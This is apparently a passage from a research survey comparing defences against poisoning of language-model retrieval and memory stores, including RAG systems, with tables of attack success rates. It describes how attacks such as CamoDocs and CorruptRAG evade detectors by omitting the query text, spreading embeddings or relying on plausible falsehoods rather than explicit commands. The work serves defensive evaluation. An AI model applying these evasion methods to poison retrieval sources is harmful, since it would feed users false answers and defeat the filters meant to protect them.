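| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the question's text | 8% | 75% |
| Outlier detector (isolation forest) | 62% | 76% |
| Language-model filter | 60% | 71% |
| Reranking by a cross-encoder | 62% | 62% |
| Vote among groups of documents | 55% | 59% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 8% | 29% |

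Searching for the question's text works very well against PoisonedRAG but is nearly useless when poisoned documents omit the question. TrustRAG's clustering, the other effective method, also became less effective. When Jung and colleagues removed the step that spreads the embeddings, the attack's success rate against TrustRAG fell from 29% to about 12%. This suggests that spreading the embeddings would also weaken other detectors that look for tight groups, such as GuardRAG, although the study did not test it.

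Removing these signals makes the attack less successful on some datasets. Across the seven defences, CamoDocs succeeded on average 61% of the time on HotpotQA with Llama, but only 32% on Natural Questions and 25% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG averaged 42–44% on all three. Putting the question back into the CamoDocs texts raised the averages on Natural Questions and MS MARCO to 43% and 47%, but the text search then caught most of them. Zou and colleagues had seen the same contrast between HotpotQA and Natural Questions. An attacker can therefore drop the question without losing much success only where the false text is already close enough to the query.

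The language-model filter's results support Gowda's explanation for GPT-4o-mini's perfect score. On HotpotQA with Llama, prompt injection, which relies on explicit instructions, succeeded 31% of the time against the filter. CorruptRAG, which relies mostly on a false claim, succeeded 71% of the time. Both attacks used one document per question. A language model can recognise a command in a document much more easily than a plausible falsehood.

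Jung and colleagues also show why TrustRAG looks good on older benchmarks. They tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, which a model can't answer from memory. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Accuracy with no documents was 3.3%, so TrustRAG kept only about a tenth of the benefit of retrieval. No setting of its clustering threshold raised accuracy above 12.6%.

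On HotpotQA, the model answered 37.2% of questions correctly without documents, 49.1% with them, and 43.7% with TrustRAG, which kept just over half of the gain from retrieval. Under the CamoDocs attack, accuracy with TrustRAG was 33.8%, lower than with no retrieval. Much of TrustRAG's high accuracy in Quan and colleagues' comparison may likewise come from questions that the models could answer without documents.

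Jung and colleagues did not test MEMSAD or RAGSentinel, which have the two main certificates. They tested RobustRAG with poisoned documents in the majority, where neither its certificate nor RAGSentinel's theorem applies. A useful test would add a single CamoDocs document to nine clean ones. The document's accurate text might pull its hidden-state shift towards the clean group, which would shrink the separation that RAGSentinel's theorem needs.

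Leaving out the question would probably make the poisoned entry less similar to the victim query, so MEMSAD would be less likely to detect it. The entry could still reach the top k wherever the clean entries also score low.

### The detectors side by side

The results below come from different tests, so they don't show which detector is best. "Partly" means a defender can check part of the assumption before an attack.

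| Detector | Promise | Main assumption | Can the defender check it? | Measured result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | Flags an entry with a large enough similarity gap | The victim query is in the history, and a clean entry matches it well | Partly: for known queries, but not the attacker's gap | Caught 40% of MINJA and 20% of InjecMEM entries, with no false alarms | 0.8 milliseconds per entry |
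| RAGSentinel | No poison in the final context | Clean documents are the majority and agree very closely | Partly: agreement on a trusted store | Attacker's answer for 6% of questions, against 43% undefended | Half the documents; about 0.5 seconds per query |
| RobustRAG | Limits the answers an attacker can cause | The number of poisoned documents stays below a set limit | No | Attacker's answer for 16% of questions in the same test | About 2.6 seconds per query |
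| SMSR signatures | Rejects entries without a valid tag | The key is secret and authorised writers are honest | Partly: key handling, but not honesty | Blocked every direct insertion, but no entries from authorised writers | No extra model calls |
| Conformal threshold | Limits average false alarms | New clean documents resemble the calibration set | Partly: on recent documents known to be clean | 0.6% false positives for a 1% target, on emails | At least 99 clean documents for a 1% limit |
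| Mahalanobis distance | None | Poison lies outside the normal spread of clean documents | Partly: the clean spread, but not the poison | Caught over 95% in medical collections; AUROC 0.42–0.69 in a memory store | A large, relevant clean sample |
| GPT-4o-mini check | None | Poison is recognisable from its wording | No | Caught all 20 entries from each attack, with no false alarms in 50 | 1.2 seconds per entry |
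| GMTP | None | The attack leaves unlikely words that drive similarity | No | Removed at least 96.7% in the main tests, but 50% after very light optimisation | About 5% of clean documents or fewer |
| GuardRAG | None | Poisoned documents form one tight group | No | Removed 87–100%, or 72% when the attacker had feedback | Up to 36% of clean documents when they agree closely |
| TrustRAG | None | Poison forms clusters or conflicts with what the model knows | No | Attacker's answer for 16% of questions with PoisonedRAG, and 29% with CamoDocs in a separate test | About nine tenths of retrieval's benefit on NeoQA |
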